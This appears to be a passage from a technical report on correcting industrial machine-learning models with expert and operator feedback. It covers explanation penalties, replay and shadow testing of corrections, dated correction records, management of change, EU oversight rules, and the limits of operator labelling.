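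The correction did not fully work for ordinary colour images. The team tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000, but the network still used the background in some runs. They explain that the other network, once it could no longer use the gel, relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which ordinary colour images do not record. A penalty can discourage a network from using the wrong inputs, but the remaining inputs must contain enough information to replace them.

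### Joining logic rules to an image network

An inspector may find it easier to reject a sentence than to mark pixels. Müller, März and colleagues (2022), in *An Interactive Explanatory AI System for Industrial Quality Control*, propose a system in which an image network finds the defects and logic rules decide whether they matter. They built a demonstrator with 7,348 images of metal castings:

1. They outlined the defects in 86 images by hand and used them, together with simple "defect" or "no defect" labels for the rest, to train the network to outline defects.
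2. A program describes each defect by its size, its distance from the centre and how elongated it is.
3. A second program learns if-then rules from these descriptions, such as a rule that a part with a large defect at the outer rim is defective.
4. The screen shows the verdict and its reasons in words, and the inspector can reject either.

If the inspector accepts the verdict "defective" but rejects the reason, the program adds an artificial part that meets the rejected rule's condition and has the label "ok". If the learning program keeps the rule, it then has to count this part as an error. Unlike CAIPI, which changes the irrelevant input and keeps the label, this method keeps the condition and reverses the label. It has no equivalent correction for the verdict "ok", where a rejected reason shows only that the rules are incomplete and need more data.

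The demonstrator learned three rules with 98% accuracy in less than ten seconds, fast enough to update while an inspector is working. But the researchers had labelled the 86 training parts as acceptable or defective "more-or-less arbitrarily", so the accuracy does not show that the system makes good decisions about quality. The researchers planned to study the system with users and apply it to other products, but had not yet done either.

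### Tests on castings, welds and a metal press

Gramelt, Höfer and Schmid (2024), in *Interactive Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial Settings*, adapted CAIPI to inspection at Porsche Digital. When a simulated inspector outlined a defect, the program added copies of the image that zoomed in or out on the defect. In some tests, whenever the model was wrong, the inspector also reviewed the most similar image with the same label and the most similar one with the other label. The table shows accuracy after the last round of retraining.

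| What the inspector reviewed | Castings, 10 rounds | Welds, 7 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels of random images | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Labels of uncertain images | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Labels of uncertain and similar images | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Labels and explanations (CAIPI) | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| CAIPI with similar images | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Showing similar images helped about as much as correcting explanations, which takes the inspector longer. For castings, doing both was only one point better than labelling the similar images alone. The weld accuracies all appear to be multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that there were 40 test images. If so, the five-point lead is a difference of two images.

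The best evidence from an industrial machine comes from *Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann et al., 2024, revised 2025). The researchers recorded the force on a high-speed metal press during each stroke and trained a network to recognise strokes that tore the part. In the training data, all normal strokes came from slow runs and all defective ones from fast runs. The test data reversed this pattern. The network had partly learned to recognise speed, and its test accuracy was 66%.

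An expert marked four stretches of the force curve that vary with speed and together make up about a quarter of its length. Penalising the network for using two of them raised accuracy to 78%, and penalising it for using all four raised accuracy to 82%. A network trained on normal and defective strokes recorded at the same speeds reached 95%, although on a different selection of test runs. Better data may therefore help more than corrected explanations if a plant can record both kinds of stroke at the same speeds. Some of the marked stretches also cover the forming of the part, so the penalty may have kept the network from using real signs of tearing.

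Kraus and colleagues can also penalise a frequency instead of a stretch of time. In their example, a defective roller beside a water pipe adds a regular pulse to the flow readings. The pulse runs through the whole recording, so an expert could not mark the stretch of time it affects without marking everything. Their program converts the explanation into frequencies and penalises the one that the expert marks.

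### Removing an input or fixing its direction

If an input is never relevant, the engineer can delete it. In the pump example, deleting the bypass tag and retraining is easier than either correction method and doesn't require choosing λ₁. Some transparent models also let users reduce an input's influence without deleting it. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) describes EluciDebug, an email sorter in which users raise or lower the importance of individual words.

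Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, used engineers' knowledge to choose inputs for a model that helped control chillers at two sites. The model had to predict how new settings would affect energy use. Early versions often ignored the settings, because the old controller had rarely varied them and the other measurements were enough to predict energy use under that controller.

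The team worked with cooling experts to cut the measurements from 176 to 50. They started with the settings that directly affect each prediction and added a few important measurements, leaving out known significant confounders. They chose inputs separately for different predictions because water flow may depend on only a few settings, while energy use depends on almost all of them. The model's overall prediction error sometimes rose, but the team accepted this because the model responded more realistically to changed settings. The finished system used about 9% and 13% less energy than conventional control at the two sites. The trials were too short to show how much the choice of inputs contributed.

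Choosing inputs was not always enough. The model still failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use until the team trained it only on data from its own trial settings, which varied more than the old controller's. The team left out the old controller's data even though there was about ten times as much of it.

A *direction constraint* keeps an input but lets it affect the prediction in only one direction. An engineer might require that more vibration never lowers the predicted risk of failure. In a linear model, this means forbidding a negative weight on vibration. Some programs for building decision trees also offer direction constraints.

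Such a constraint can block a false relation without supplying the true one. In the distillation example, more reflux raised purity, but the controller's actions made the relation negative in the data. If an engineer forbids negative slopes, the best remaining fit is a slope of zero. The model then no longer uses reflux, which is safer than recommending the wrong change but still gives no useful advice. It also becomes a worse soft sensor, because it loses a relation that predicted purity.

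The direction of an input's effect may depend on conditions. In data from Luo and colleagues, two chillers used more energy than one at a cooling load of about 200 tons but less at 800 tons. A constraint that more chillers always use more energy would be wrong at high load. The team checked whether the model's responses had the expected direction and size, but did not enforce directions.

### When the model moves to a correlated input

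Deleting or penalising an input does not remove its information from other inputs. Suppose the pump's log also includes f, which is 1 when water flows through the filter and 0 when the bypass carries it instead. Then b = 1 − f in every record, and the original model is identical to

log-odds of failure = 2 + v − 6f

This version never uses the bypass tag, so its penalty is zero, but it makes the same predictions as before. CAIPI has the same problem because its copies change b but not f, so the model learns that f is the more reliable sign of failure.

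After the first correction, the press network still relied on other stretches of the curve that varied with speed, so the expert had to mark all four. Kraus and colleagues also planted two false clues in sleep recordings, a short pattern and a constant frequency. Accuracy was 10% without correction, 24% when they penalised only the pattern, 4% when they penalised only the frequency, and 48% when they penalised both. A network trained on clean recordings reached 62%.

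An expert who knows the piping can mark b and f together, but this may discard useful information, because low flow through the filter could also be a sign of a failing pump. Running the healthy pump for a day with the bypass open would produce records that contradict both versions of the false rule, without anyone having to list every correlated input.

### Misleading explanations and too many marks

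Both methods assume that the explanation shows what the model really uses. Schramowski and colleagues name this as one of two basic assumptions; the other is that the expert's feedback is correct. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), an earlier account of CAIPI, warns that a model's explanations "can be arbitrarily bad" at the start of learning, so experts should not begin correcting them too soon.

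The penalty also works less well for on/off signals. It measures how the output responds to a small change in the bypass tag, but the tag is always either 0 or 1. A neural network's output can be flat near both values and still change sharply in between. The penalty is then close to zero even though opening the bypass still triggers an alarm. CAIPI avoids this problem because its copies contain the switched value. After using the penalty, an engineer can check the result by switching the tag in some test records.

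Explanations can also be poor when the predictions are good. One of Gramelt and colleagues' networks classified every test casting correctly, but the highest-scoring pixel in its heat map fell inside the expert-outlined defect in only about half of the defective castings. For the best weld network, which was 94% accurate, the figure was 22%. If the heat maps were wrong, not the networks, an inspector would spend time correcting reasons that the networks never used.

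Correction takes less work when one mark can cover many records. The biologist's decision about the background applied to every leaf, and the press expert's four stretches applied to every stroke. Scratches and pores appear in different places, so an inspector has to outline them one by one. The casting test required 420 reviews, in ten rounds of 42.

Experts may not need to mark every training record. On a public fault-detection dataset with a planted pattern, Kraus and colleagues raised accuracy from 74% to 88% by marking 5% of the records, and to 93% by marking all of them. Performance fell only slightly when up to 10% of the marks were wrong. But these errors were random, whereas an expert with a mistaken belief would repeat the same error on every record. The order in which people see good and bad explanations seems to matter less. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*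 (2025) reports two experiments with 713 people in total and found no significant problem from the order.

Some researchers try to do without the expert's marks. *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection* (2026) first trains a network to find surface defects, then trains a second one with the same design and penalises it if its heat maps differ from those of the first. But if the first network relies on the background, the second will probably learn to do the same.

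## Testing a correction and keeping it current

A correction can fail to remove a false rule, and it can also damage rules that were right. A plant can check for both in five steps:

1. Replay the correction on dated records from before and after the change.
2. Measure the corrected model's performance on held-out data.
3. Check that it still gets old cases right.
4. Run it alongside the old model without acting on its output.
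5. Release it with a way back.

### Replaying dated records

The failure predictor from earlier has a false rule that a pump vibrating at more than 4 mm/s will fail. The predictor covers ten pumps of an old type and the feed pump, which a crew replaced on 3 May with a larger model that runs safely at up to 6 mm/s. An engineer drafts two corrections. Draft A raises the limit to 6 mm/s for every pump, while draft B raises it only for the new one. The engineer then runs the original rule and both drafts on every past episode of vibration above 4 mm/s. The table shows invented counts of the alarms each version raises.

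| Episodes | Number | Original model | Draft A | Draft B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old type of pump, failing | 40 | 40 | 15 | 40 |
| New pump, sound | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| New pump, failing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The original model and draft A have the same total accuracy, each being right in 42 of the 67 episodes. Draft A misses 25 real failures, but only the separate rows show this. The replay tests whether a correction about the new pump leaves every prediction about the old type unchanged, as it should. The last row is weak evidence, because a model that missed half of the new pump's faults would still detect both faults in that row one time in four.

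The replay must give the model only the data that it would have had at the time. Laboratory results arrive hours after a sample is taken, but a log may store them under the time of the sample. If the replay gives a soft sensor these results before they would have arrived, the sensor will look more accurate than it can be in use.

### Held-out data and old cases

The memory-bank tests showed that checking a correction only on the reviewed cases is not enough. It must also be checked on held-out records, and after an equipment change, the records for that equipment must date from after the change. Otherwise, when a pump is replaced, for example, the old pump's failures will count against a correct rule for the new one.

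Held-out records become less useful each time engineers test a correction on them. Suppose a team tries 20 useless corrections, each with a 5% chance of passing the test, and keeps any that pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that the team keeps at least one is 64%. Setting aside new records every month reduces this problem.

Ripple-down rules protect old cases by storing them, and a plant can do the same with any model. It can keep a list of cases that the model handled correctly, rerun them after each correction, and count how many cases the correction fixed and how many it broke. In one test, Gopal and Krishnan found ten cases fixed and four broken. If a correction were as likely to break a case as to fix one, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The split of 19 to two for their mined rules would occur about once in 4,500 trials.

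Even with a good split, someone should read the broken cases, because one of them may be a dangerous fault. Other cases should change, such as those describing a scrapped valve, and the engineer can remove these from the list and note why.

Models that receive rules as text need a further check because they may not follow a corrected rule. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked language models which maintenance action fits a given set of sensor conditions. It then reversed the comparisons in the conditions, so that "above" became "below", and added the option "None of the above". The leading model still chose the original action 63% of the time. Some of those actions may have remained reasonable, and newer models may do better. But the result suggests testing readings on both sides of a corrected limit, such as 5.9 and 6.1 mm/s, to see whether the answer changes.

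### Shadow running

In *shadow running*, the corrected model receives live data and stores its predictions, but operators still see only the old model's alarms. This can reveal problems that a replay misses, such as a renamed sensor tag or a signal that arrives too late.

Two weeks of shadow running may be enough to confirm that false alarms have stopped. If the old model raises three a week about the new pump and the correction has no effect, the chance of two weeks without one is about 0.25%. But if the pump develops a real fault once a year on average, the chance of seeing one in those two weeks is about 4%. Shadow running is therefore a weak test for missed faults, which are the greater danger when a correction silences alarms. Engineers can partly compensate by replaying recorded faults from similar pumps.

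Maintenance can also make the comparison inconclusive. If the old model raises an alarm and the crew replaces a bearing, nobody will find out whether the pump would have failed. The crew's description of the old bearing may be the only evidence of which model was right. For models that control equipment, shadow running shows which settings the corrected model would have chosen, but not how the process would have responded.

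### Release and fallback

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance on using AI in the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance recommends testing an AI system first on infrastructure built for testing, then on more realistic systems outside production, including ones with real hardware, and only then in production. The advice concerns whole AI systems, but the same order suits a large correction.

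CISA also recommends recording a known good state, logging the system's inputs and outputs, and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI. For the pump, the plant might withdraw the correction if the crew finds a damaged bearing that the corrected model missed.

Going back to the previous model isn't always safe, because it restores the false rule. For the feed pump, this only brings back false alarms. But if a crew replaced a robust pump with a more delicate one, the old model would miss failures. A fixed alarm at the manufacturer's limit would then be a better fallback.

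### Conflicts between corrections and data

A new correction may contradict an older one, the recorded data or both. Two simple policies are to follow the newest correction or to follow the data, but either can give the wrong answer for the same pump.

Suppose the new feed pump kept the old one's tag, so the log doesn't distinguish between them. In May, a technician enters the rule that the feed pump is sound at up to 6 mm/s and failing above that. The log contains 300 records, all from the old pump, in which this tag showed 4 to 6 mm/s before a failure. If the plant trusts those records over the technician, it will reject a correct rule.

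In August, contractors run a compressor beside the pump, and it shakes the floor. The pump's vibration reads 7 mm/s, and an operator who is tired of the alarms enters a rule that the pump is sound at up to 8 mm/s. The company now has several pumps of the new model. One of them has exceeded 6 mm/s five times, and the crew found a damaged bearing on four of those occasions. If the newest correction overrides earlier ones, the alarm won't sound for a damaged bearing when vibration is at or below 8 mm/s.

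The policies fail because neither accounts for what the records describe. The records that contradict the May rule come from a different pump, while those that contradict the August rule come from the same model. The operator is still right about the compressor, so the best solution is to keep the May rule and add a narrow exception for when the compressor is running. The exception should apply only while the bearing is cool, because a bearing can fail while the floor is shaking.

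*Belief revision*, a branch of logic, studies how to add a new belief to existing ones without contradiction. *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* (Rago and Martinez, 2024) applies it to rules that users supply in response to a model's explanations. The paper represents what is known about a model as two sets of rules. One set has a rule for each known case, listing all the case's inputs and its class. The other has general rules that explain the model's behaviour. Two rules conflict if some case meets the conditions of both and no class satisfies both conclusions.

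Under this definition, the May rule conflicts with the old records because the two pumps share a tag, so the old pump's cases meet the rule's condition. If the technician adds "and the date is 3 May or later", no old case meets the condition and the conflict disappears. Many apparent conflicts between experts and data may arise because a rule is missing a condition like this.

For the conflicts that remain, Rago and Martinez propose different priorities at different stages.

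| Stage | Who gives feedback | What gives way in a conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | One user | Existing rules and cases |
| Evaluation | A small group | Either side |
| Deployment | A large group | The feedback |

The last row does not suit most plants. Rago and Martinez justify scepticism after deployment by citing the large number of users and possible legal issues. In a plant, the users are a few identifiable experts. Equipment changes mostly happen after deployment, so a sceptical system could reject the May rule when the plant needs it.

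Two other ideas from Rago and Martinez are more useful here. Under a condition called *relevance*, the system may remove an old rule only if it contributes to a conflict, so a new vibration limit can't delete the rule about hot bearings. The system can also accept part of the feedback, as with the compressor exception, but they warn that this can introduce bias if the accepted part covers only some of the cases the user meant.

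They also define a measure of how well a rule agrees with the model:

coherence = (covered cases where the model predicts a class the rule allows) / (all covered cases)

Suppose the May rule covers 200 readings from June. If the model agrees with the rule on 30 of them, coherence is 0.15, and an overlay has to correct the other 170. If retraining raises coherence to 0.99, the overlay may no longer be needed. Rago and Martinez suggest that a measure like this could indicate when to retrain.

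Their framework is theoretical and does not yet cover feedback that accumulates over time, which they leave to future work. In one of their examples, a user corrects a single case and then rejects a general rule that covers it. The first correction may already have resolved a conflict that the second raises, so corrections can't always be judged separately. Logicians distinguish revision, which corrects a mistaken belief about an unchanged world, from update, which follows a change in the world. Fixing a wrong label is a revision, while changing a rule after a pump is replaced is an update, because the old rule was true of the old pump.

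### Why corrections go out of date

Like a learned rule, a correction describes particular equipment, so replacing that equipment can make it false. It can also go out of date when a temporary condition ends, such as when contractors remove their compressor. If someone retrains the model on new data, an overlay may adjust a prediction that is already right.

Corrections that silence alarms are the hardest to notice when they go out of date. Operators will complain if a correction causes false alarms, but they won't see that it is wrongly suppressing alarms until something breaks. Corrections that silence alarms therefore need to be reviewed even when nobody has noticed a problem.

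A short record makes this possible. The table gives entries for the two corrections to the feed pump.

| Field | May rule | August exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author | Maintenance technician | Night-shift operator |
| Reason | The crew fitted a larger pump | A compressor shakes the floor |
| Equipment concerned | Feed pump, new model only | Feed pump, while the compressor runs |
| True since | 3 May | 12 August |
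| Entered on | 6 May | 14 August |
| Review when | Someone replaces the pump or its vibration sensor | The compressor leaves, or on 31 August at the latest |

The record has two dates because a replay has to split the data at the date the equipment changed, not the date someone entered the rule. The author's name lets a later engineer ask what the operator saw. The reason matters most in a conflict, because it shows whether two people disagree about the same situation or are describing different ones. It is usually better to tie a review to an event than to a calendar date, but the August exception needs both in case nobody reports that the compressor is gone.

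### The upkeep of 118 rules

De Silva and colleagues describe how much work a large rule set takes. Their rules detect faults in building equipment such as air handlers, chillers and boilers. The programme began in 2011 with 18 rules for three types of equipment and grew over seven years and 11 major updates to 118 active rules for 16 types.

Ten experts contributed. A reliability engineer developed the rules, a system administrator coded them, and a committee of two to eight people met biweekly (presumably every two weeks) to refine the logic. A new rule typically took about 30 minutes to code but much longer to test, document and finish, which included writing an explanation of possible causes and troubleshooting steps for technicians. The team also monitored savings over six months, which gave it evidence that didn't depend on complaints about alarms, and used the results to refine the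 rules.

If the committee met throughout the seven years, it held about 180 meetings while the set grew by 100 rules. These figures do not measure the work of correcting a learned model, because experts wrote the rules and much of the growth came from covering new equipment. They still show that coding a rule is a small part of the work, so tools that let an operator change a model in seconds save time on the shortest step.

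More rules require more upkeep. If each of the 118 rules depended on one piece of equipment or one setting that changes once a decade, about 12 rules would go out of date every year.

### Management of change

Many plants already review changes before making them, using a procedure called *management of change*. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires it at sites that hold large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. The review covers the technical reason for a change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. A good record of a model correction contains much of the same information.

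The US rule dates from 1992 and does not mention machine learning models. It covers changes to technology, equipment and operating procedures, so it would probably apply to a correction that moves an alarm limit in an operating procedure, but probably not to a new label for one inspection photograph. CISA suggests that operators and engineers put the recommendations of advisory AI systems through an existing change management process. That suggestion covers a model's advice to replace a bearing, for example, but not an expert's edit to the model.

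It would make sense to review any correction that can silence a safety-related alarm in the same way as a change to the alarm itself. Reviewing every correction this way is impractical, because a detector such as DAICS can need several an hour. A plant could accept small corrections immediately and let them expire after a few days unless an engineer reviews them together and makes them permanent.

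Management of change can also help keep models current. If the form for an equipment change lists the models that use data from that equipment, staff know the date and cause of a shift before any drift detector could find it. The US rule on management of change exempts replacements in kind, such as a new sensor that meets the same specification. This is reasonable for the equipment but risky for models that rely on a particular sensor's noise, so ordinary maintenance orders should also list the models that use the equipment's data.

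### Human oversight under EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, including by overriding or stopping them. Whether this applies to an industrial model depends largely on whether the model is a *safety component*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, narrowed that term. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

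Systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation, quality control and similar functions do not qualify. A model that only schedules pump maintenance or rejects scratched parts would therefore usually fall outside the definition, while a detector that stops a press when someone's hand is in the way would qualify. Because the definition depends on the consequences of failure, the pump model could also qualify if the plant relied on it to prevent a toxic leak.

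A safety component of a product such as pressure equipment counts as a high-risk system only if the product also requires a third-party conformity assessment. The European Union postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and moved machinery to a separate route.

| High-risk safety component | Source of the oversight requirement | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
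| In products such as pressure equipment | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| In machinery | Machinery Regulation, through further acts that the European Commission must adopt | By 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, these oversight requirements do not yet apply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that harmonised standards for AI in machinery are not yet available, but that the regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply.

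A high-risk system already on the market or in use before the relevant date comes under the AI Act's requirements only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A correction could therefore bring an older system under the Act if it counts as a significant design change. Fixing a few labels or a vibration limit probably does not count, but replacing a set of readable rules with a neural network probably does. A dated record of each correction would help a plant show which kind of change it had made.

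## What operator feedback cannot reliably do

People often can't tell when a model is wrong, because they misjudge an alarm or because no alarm sounds. The oversight requirements in EU law and every method of correcting a model depend on people being able to tell.

### How a few wrong labels hide many faults

Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alarms, of which only 50 are real, and skilled operators confirm 80% of the real alarms and dismiss 95% of the false ones.

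| | Operator says "fault" | Operator says "normal" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real alarms (50) | 40 | 10 |
| False alarms (950) | 47 | 903 |

Only 10 of the 913 "normal" labels are wrong, or 1.1%, so someone who checked a random 100 of them would most likely find one error or none. But those ten labels cover a fifth of all the real faults, and a model trained on them learns to accept similar faults. Of the 87 "fault" labels, 47 are wrong, or 54%, because false alarms outnumber real ones 19 to one and even a 5% error rate on false alarms produces that many wrong labels.

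The 80% in this example is realistic for some tasks. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) cites evidence that human inspectors can miss up to 25% of certain types of defect. To test the effect on inspection models, the researchers replaced 4%, 8% or 16% of the normal training images with images of defects. At 16%, the AUROC of five of the six detectors fell by three to five percentage points, and the sixth improved. These declines are far smaller than those of some detectors on SWaT, probably because photographed defects vary more than records from a single attack. Wrong "normal" labels should therefore do the most harm when the overlooked fault recurs in the same form.

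A plant can check the labels before using them. The table shows how three kinds of check would change the example.

| Check | Real faults labelled "normal" | Wrong "normal" labels | Wrong "fault" labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 of 50 | 1.1% | 54% |
| Another operator reviews every alarm, and the plant uses only labels on which both agree | 2 of 50 | 0.2% | 7% |
| A crew inspects the equipment after each confirmed alarm | 10 of 50 | 1.0% | 0% |
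| The crew does this, and the plant also waits a month before using "normal" labels | 2 of 50 | 0.2% | 0% |

Having a second operator review every alarm doubles the work and leaves 106 alarms undecided, 16 of them real. The figures also assume that the two operators make independent mistakes. If both look at the same screen and the ten faults the first operator overlooked don't show on it, the second will dismiss all ten as well.

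Inspection provides new evidence, but crews rarely inspect equipment after someone has dismissed the alarm. Waiting helps because some faults become apparent later. The last row assumes that routine inspections or breakdowns expose eight of the ten faults within the month, and that the crew never makes a mistake.

Some fault labels don't need an operator's judgement. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that control systems already log emergency shut-offs, circuit-breaker trips and valve interlocks with exact times, and that collecting labels from existing maintenance archives costs almost nothing extra. These logs are a good source of labels for severe failures, but they contain little information about faults that someone caught early, and maintenance records also contain errors.

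### Slow wear, many variables and new faults

Operators can label a fault correctly only if they can recognise it. *Subtle Process-Anomalies Detection Using Machine-Learning Methods* (Al Rashdan, Griffel and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where this was hard. In May 2018, two of the four fan units that cool the space around the reactor at Cooper Nuclear Station failed 15 days apart, which led to a six-day outage. The fans had no vibration sensors. The researchers trained a neural network on 36 signals the plant already recorded, and its predictions began to diverge from the real readings eight days before the first fan failed.

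The researchers argue that an operator could not have noticed this, because people cannot perceive correlations among more than a few variables, especially while attending to other duties. The study did not test people, but the claim is plausible because 36 signals form 630 pairs and 7,140 groups of three. The evidence for the network is also limited, since it comes from one failure that the researchers examined afterwards.

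The network then missed the failure of the other fan because it had no training data from a plant with only three fans running and so had not learned what was normal in that state. The operators knew that a fan was out, but they could not have worked out from this alone what the 36 signals should look like with three fans. The most useful feedback would have been a warning not to rely on the model until it had new data.

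Slow wear is difficult for operators to notice because the change each day is much smaller than the normal variation. Suppose a bearing warms by 0.1 °C a day, while its temperature varies by about 2 °C from day to day. An operator who compares today with yesterday sees only the variation. A program that compares the averages of two consecutive months can detect a rise of 3 °C, which is nearly six times the standard error if the daily variations are independent.

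Operator feedback can teach a model to accept a fault that develops slowly. Suppose the detector raises an alarm whenever a bearing is 2 °C hotter than the highest reading anyone has accepted. An operator dismisses an alarm at 62 °C because yesterday's reading was nearly as high, and later dismisses alarms at 64 °C and 66 °C for the same reason. After ten such dismissals, the model accepts a bearing 20 °C hotter than it did at first. A plant can prevent this by keeping a separate limit that is based on readings from when the bearing was new and that dismissals cannot change.

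Nobody has examples to label for a fault that has never happened. Process engineers can sometimes work out its effects from physics or simulate it, as researchers did for ethylene oxide production. An operator can at least report that a pattern is unfamiliar, if the screen offers an answer other than "normal" or "fault".

### Correct rules that look wrong

Experts may also reject a rule that is true. Qu, Arguello and Wang give an example from product reviews, where the word "problems" predicts a positive opinion, presumably because satisfied customers write "no problems". A reader who sees only the word and its weight would be inclined to delete the rule.

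The distillation column's rule that high reflux indicates low purity also contradicts physics, but deleting it from a soft sensor makes the sensor less accurate. Before deleting a rule like this, a process engineer can ask whether a controller, a maintenance crew or an operator might have produced the pattern, and then test the model without the rule on held-out data. If the rule predicts well but is wrong as advice, the plant can keep it in the soft sensor but exclude it from any system that recommends settings.

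### Factors that nobody recorded

More labels can't make up for a missing input, as Webb's argument about missing attributes implies. Suppose a pump handles two products and the log does not record which one is in the pipe. At a vibration of 5 mm/s, the pump is sound with the thick product and failing with the thin one. If the two cases are equally common and the other readings are the same, the best possible accuracy at 5 mm/s is 50%, however many such records the log has.

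More generally, the best a model can do for each combination x of recorded inputs is to predict the more common outcome. With two outcomes, its error rate therefore cannot fall below

minimum error = Σₓ P(x) × min(P(fault given x), P(normal given x))

An operator can be right to dismiss an alarm on Monday and confirm one with identical readings on Tuesday if the machine was making a different product each day. A model trained only on the readings gets contradictory labels for the same input. Adding the product as an input removes the contradiction and lowers the minimum error at 5 mm/s from 50% to zero.

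A program can combine inputs it already has, for example by taking the ratio of two flows, but it can't derive the product's name from readings that are the same for both products. An expert can supply the missing factor if someone knows it matters and the plant can record it in time for each prediction. According to Webb, experts often realise a factor is missing only after a lot of work on the rules. By then there may be years of records without it. In Webb's program, a new attribute starts as "unknown" in every old case. For the pump, someone could fill in the product's name from the production schedule. If the missing factor is the sound of the pump, nobody can recover it for the old cases, and the model can't use it until there are new records.

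Other signals sometimes contain some information about the missing factor. At Cooper, installing vibration sensors was not an option, but the process readings still gave some warning of the first failure.

Even when people know what is missing, the model may have no way to use that knowledge. In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (2007), Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues gave 13 students printed emails that a program had sorted into folders, along with its reasons, and let them write any corrections they liked. The students readily suggested different weights for words, new features, combinations of features and changes to the algorithm itself. The researchers concluded that learning algorithms would need several extensions to use these suggestions. Later methods accept rules and comments, but an expert given a screen with only two buttons still can't express most of what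 they could say.

The opposite risk is that the model follows the expert too closely. Webb's program never modifies a rule that the expert has marked as high quality, so it keeps a mistaken rule even if the data contradict it. Unless the expert is certain, marking the rule as intermediate quality is safer because the program can then refine it.

### Local repairs that don't improve the model

A correction can fix the case in front of the expert without making the model better. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, tested this with 25 machine learning practitioners and a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Each participant decided whether the model should use each of 56 words. After every deletion, the program retrained the model and updated its F1 score on a development set of reviews kept aside for this feedback.

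On the development set, average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On a separate test set that the participants never saw, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), so the experiment does not prove that the edits did harm, but it does show that the improvement participants saw on the development set did not extend to the test set.

Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, meaning that the edits suited the development reviews in particular. Overfitting may not be the whole explanation, because the participants paid little attention to the score. They deleted about 28 words each, and 14 of these deletions were consistent with the score, compared with 13 if they had chosen at random. How positive or negative a word sounded influenced their decisions about three times as much as the score did. They mostly relied on what they already believed,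 as experts also do when they delete correct rules that look wrong.

The researchers then simulated 97,200 editing sessions with three datasets, three types of model and up to 5,000 training and development examples. Editing did not reliably improve the models under any of the three decision strategies, including one fitted to the practitioners' choices. In a few extreme settings, it made a bad model only slightly better.

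These results concern single words in text, and Wu and colleagues warn that they may not apply to other tasks. A plant technician who knows that a crew replaced a valve has information missing from the data, whereas a person reading film reviews mostly knows what the model could learn by itself. The researchers recommend showing people how the whole model behaves and asking them to assess data quality and analyse errors rather than adjust individual features.

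Experts did much better in a small study, *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019). A program learned rules for finding certain kinds of sentences in one company's contracts, and four engineers who specialised in such rules selected and edited them. Within 30 minutes, each had produced a rule set with a higher F1 on other companies' contracts than a neural network trained on the same data. The rule sets' average F1 was 0.59.

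The test conditions may explain the contrast with the film reviews. The new contracts differed from the training contracts, so the engineers could help by judging which rules would still apply. They also edited whole rules about who does what in a sentence, not single words. A plant that has just changed its equipment is in a similar position, but a test with four people is too small to be conclusive.

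People also edit models that need no correction. In one experiment in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), people played blackjack with advice from a model whose intermediate concepts they could change. They made 34.6% of their changes to the accurate version. The researchers think these people were mostly exploring how the model responded. Exploring is a good way to learn about a model, but the changes should not reach the plant, so an editing tool needs a mode for trying things out that is separate from submitting a correction.

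### Giving feedback can change how people see the model

Correcting errors may also make a model seem worse than it is. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, showed 107 people 90 images from a supposed face detector. The researchers had prepared its answers by hand, with a constant accuracy of 80%. Some participants only said whether each answer was right, while others also corrected the boxes around the faces.

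Compared with participants who did not correct the boxes, those who did thought the system had changed for the worse. The paper's summary also reports lower trust and lower perceived accuracy, but neither difference was significant in this experiment. Telling participants that the system was learning from their feedback made no significant difference either.

Participants in all groups rated the system as less accurate in the last round than in the first, although the system had not changed. In two further experiments, people reviewed a program that identified the subject of textbook passages, a task in which the choice of the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion. Correcting the words had no negative effect, and participants wrongly thought the program was improving.

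The participants were online workers who spent about 11 minutes on the face task, so operators who use a system for months may form more accurate impressions. Still, a plant should not judge a correction by whether operators feel the model is getting better or worse. It can test the model on held-out records instead, and showing operators the results may also correct their impressions.

### Workload and fatigue

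Labelling takes time that operators may not have. Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, tested 25 pipeline and refinery operators with 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, probably drawing on the same research, reports that professionals took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. At 30 alarms per ten minutes, a queue began to form.

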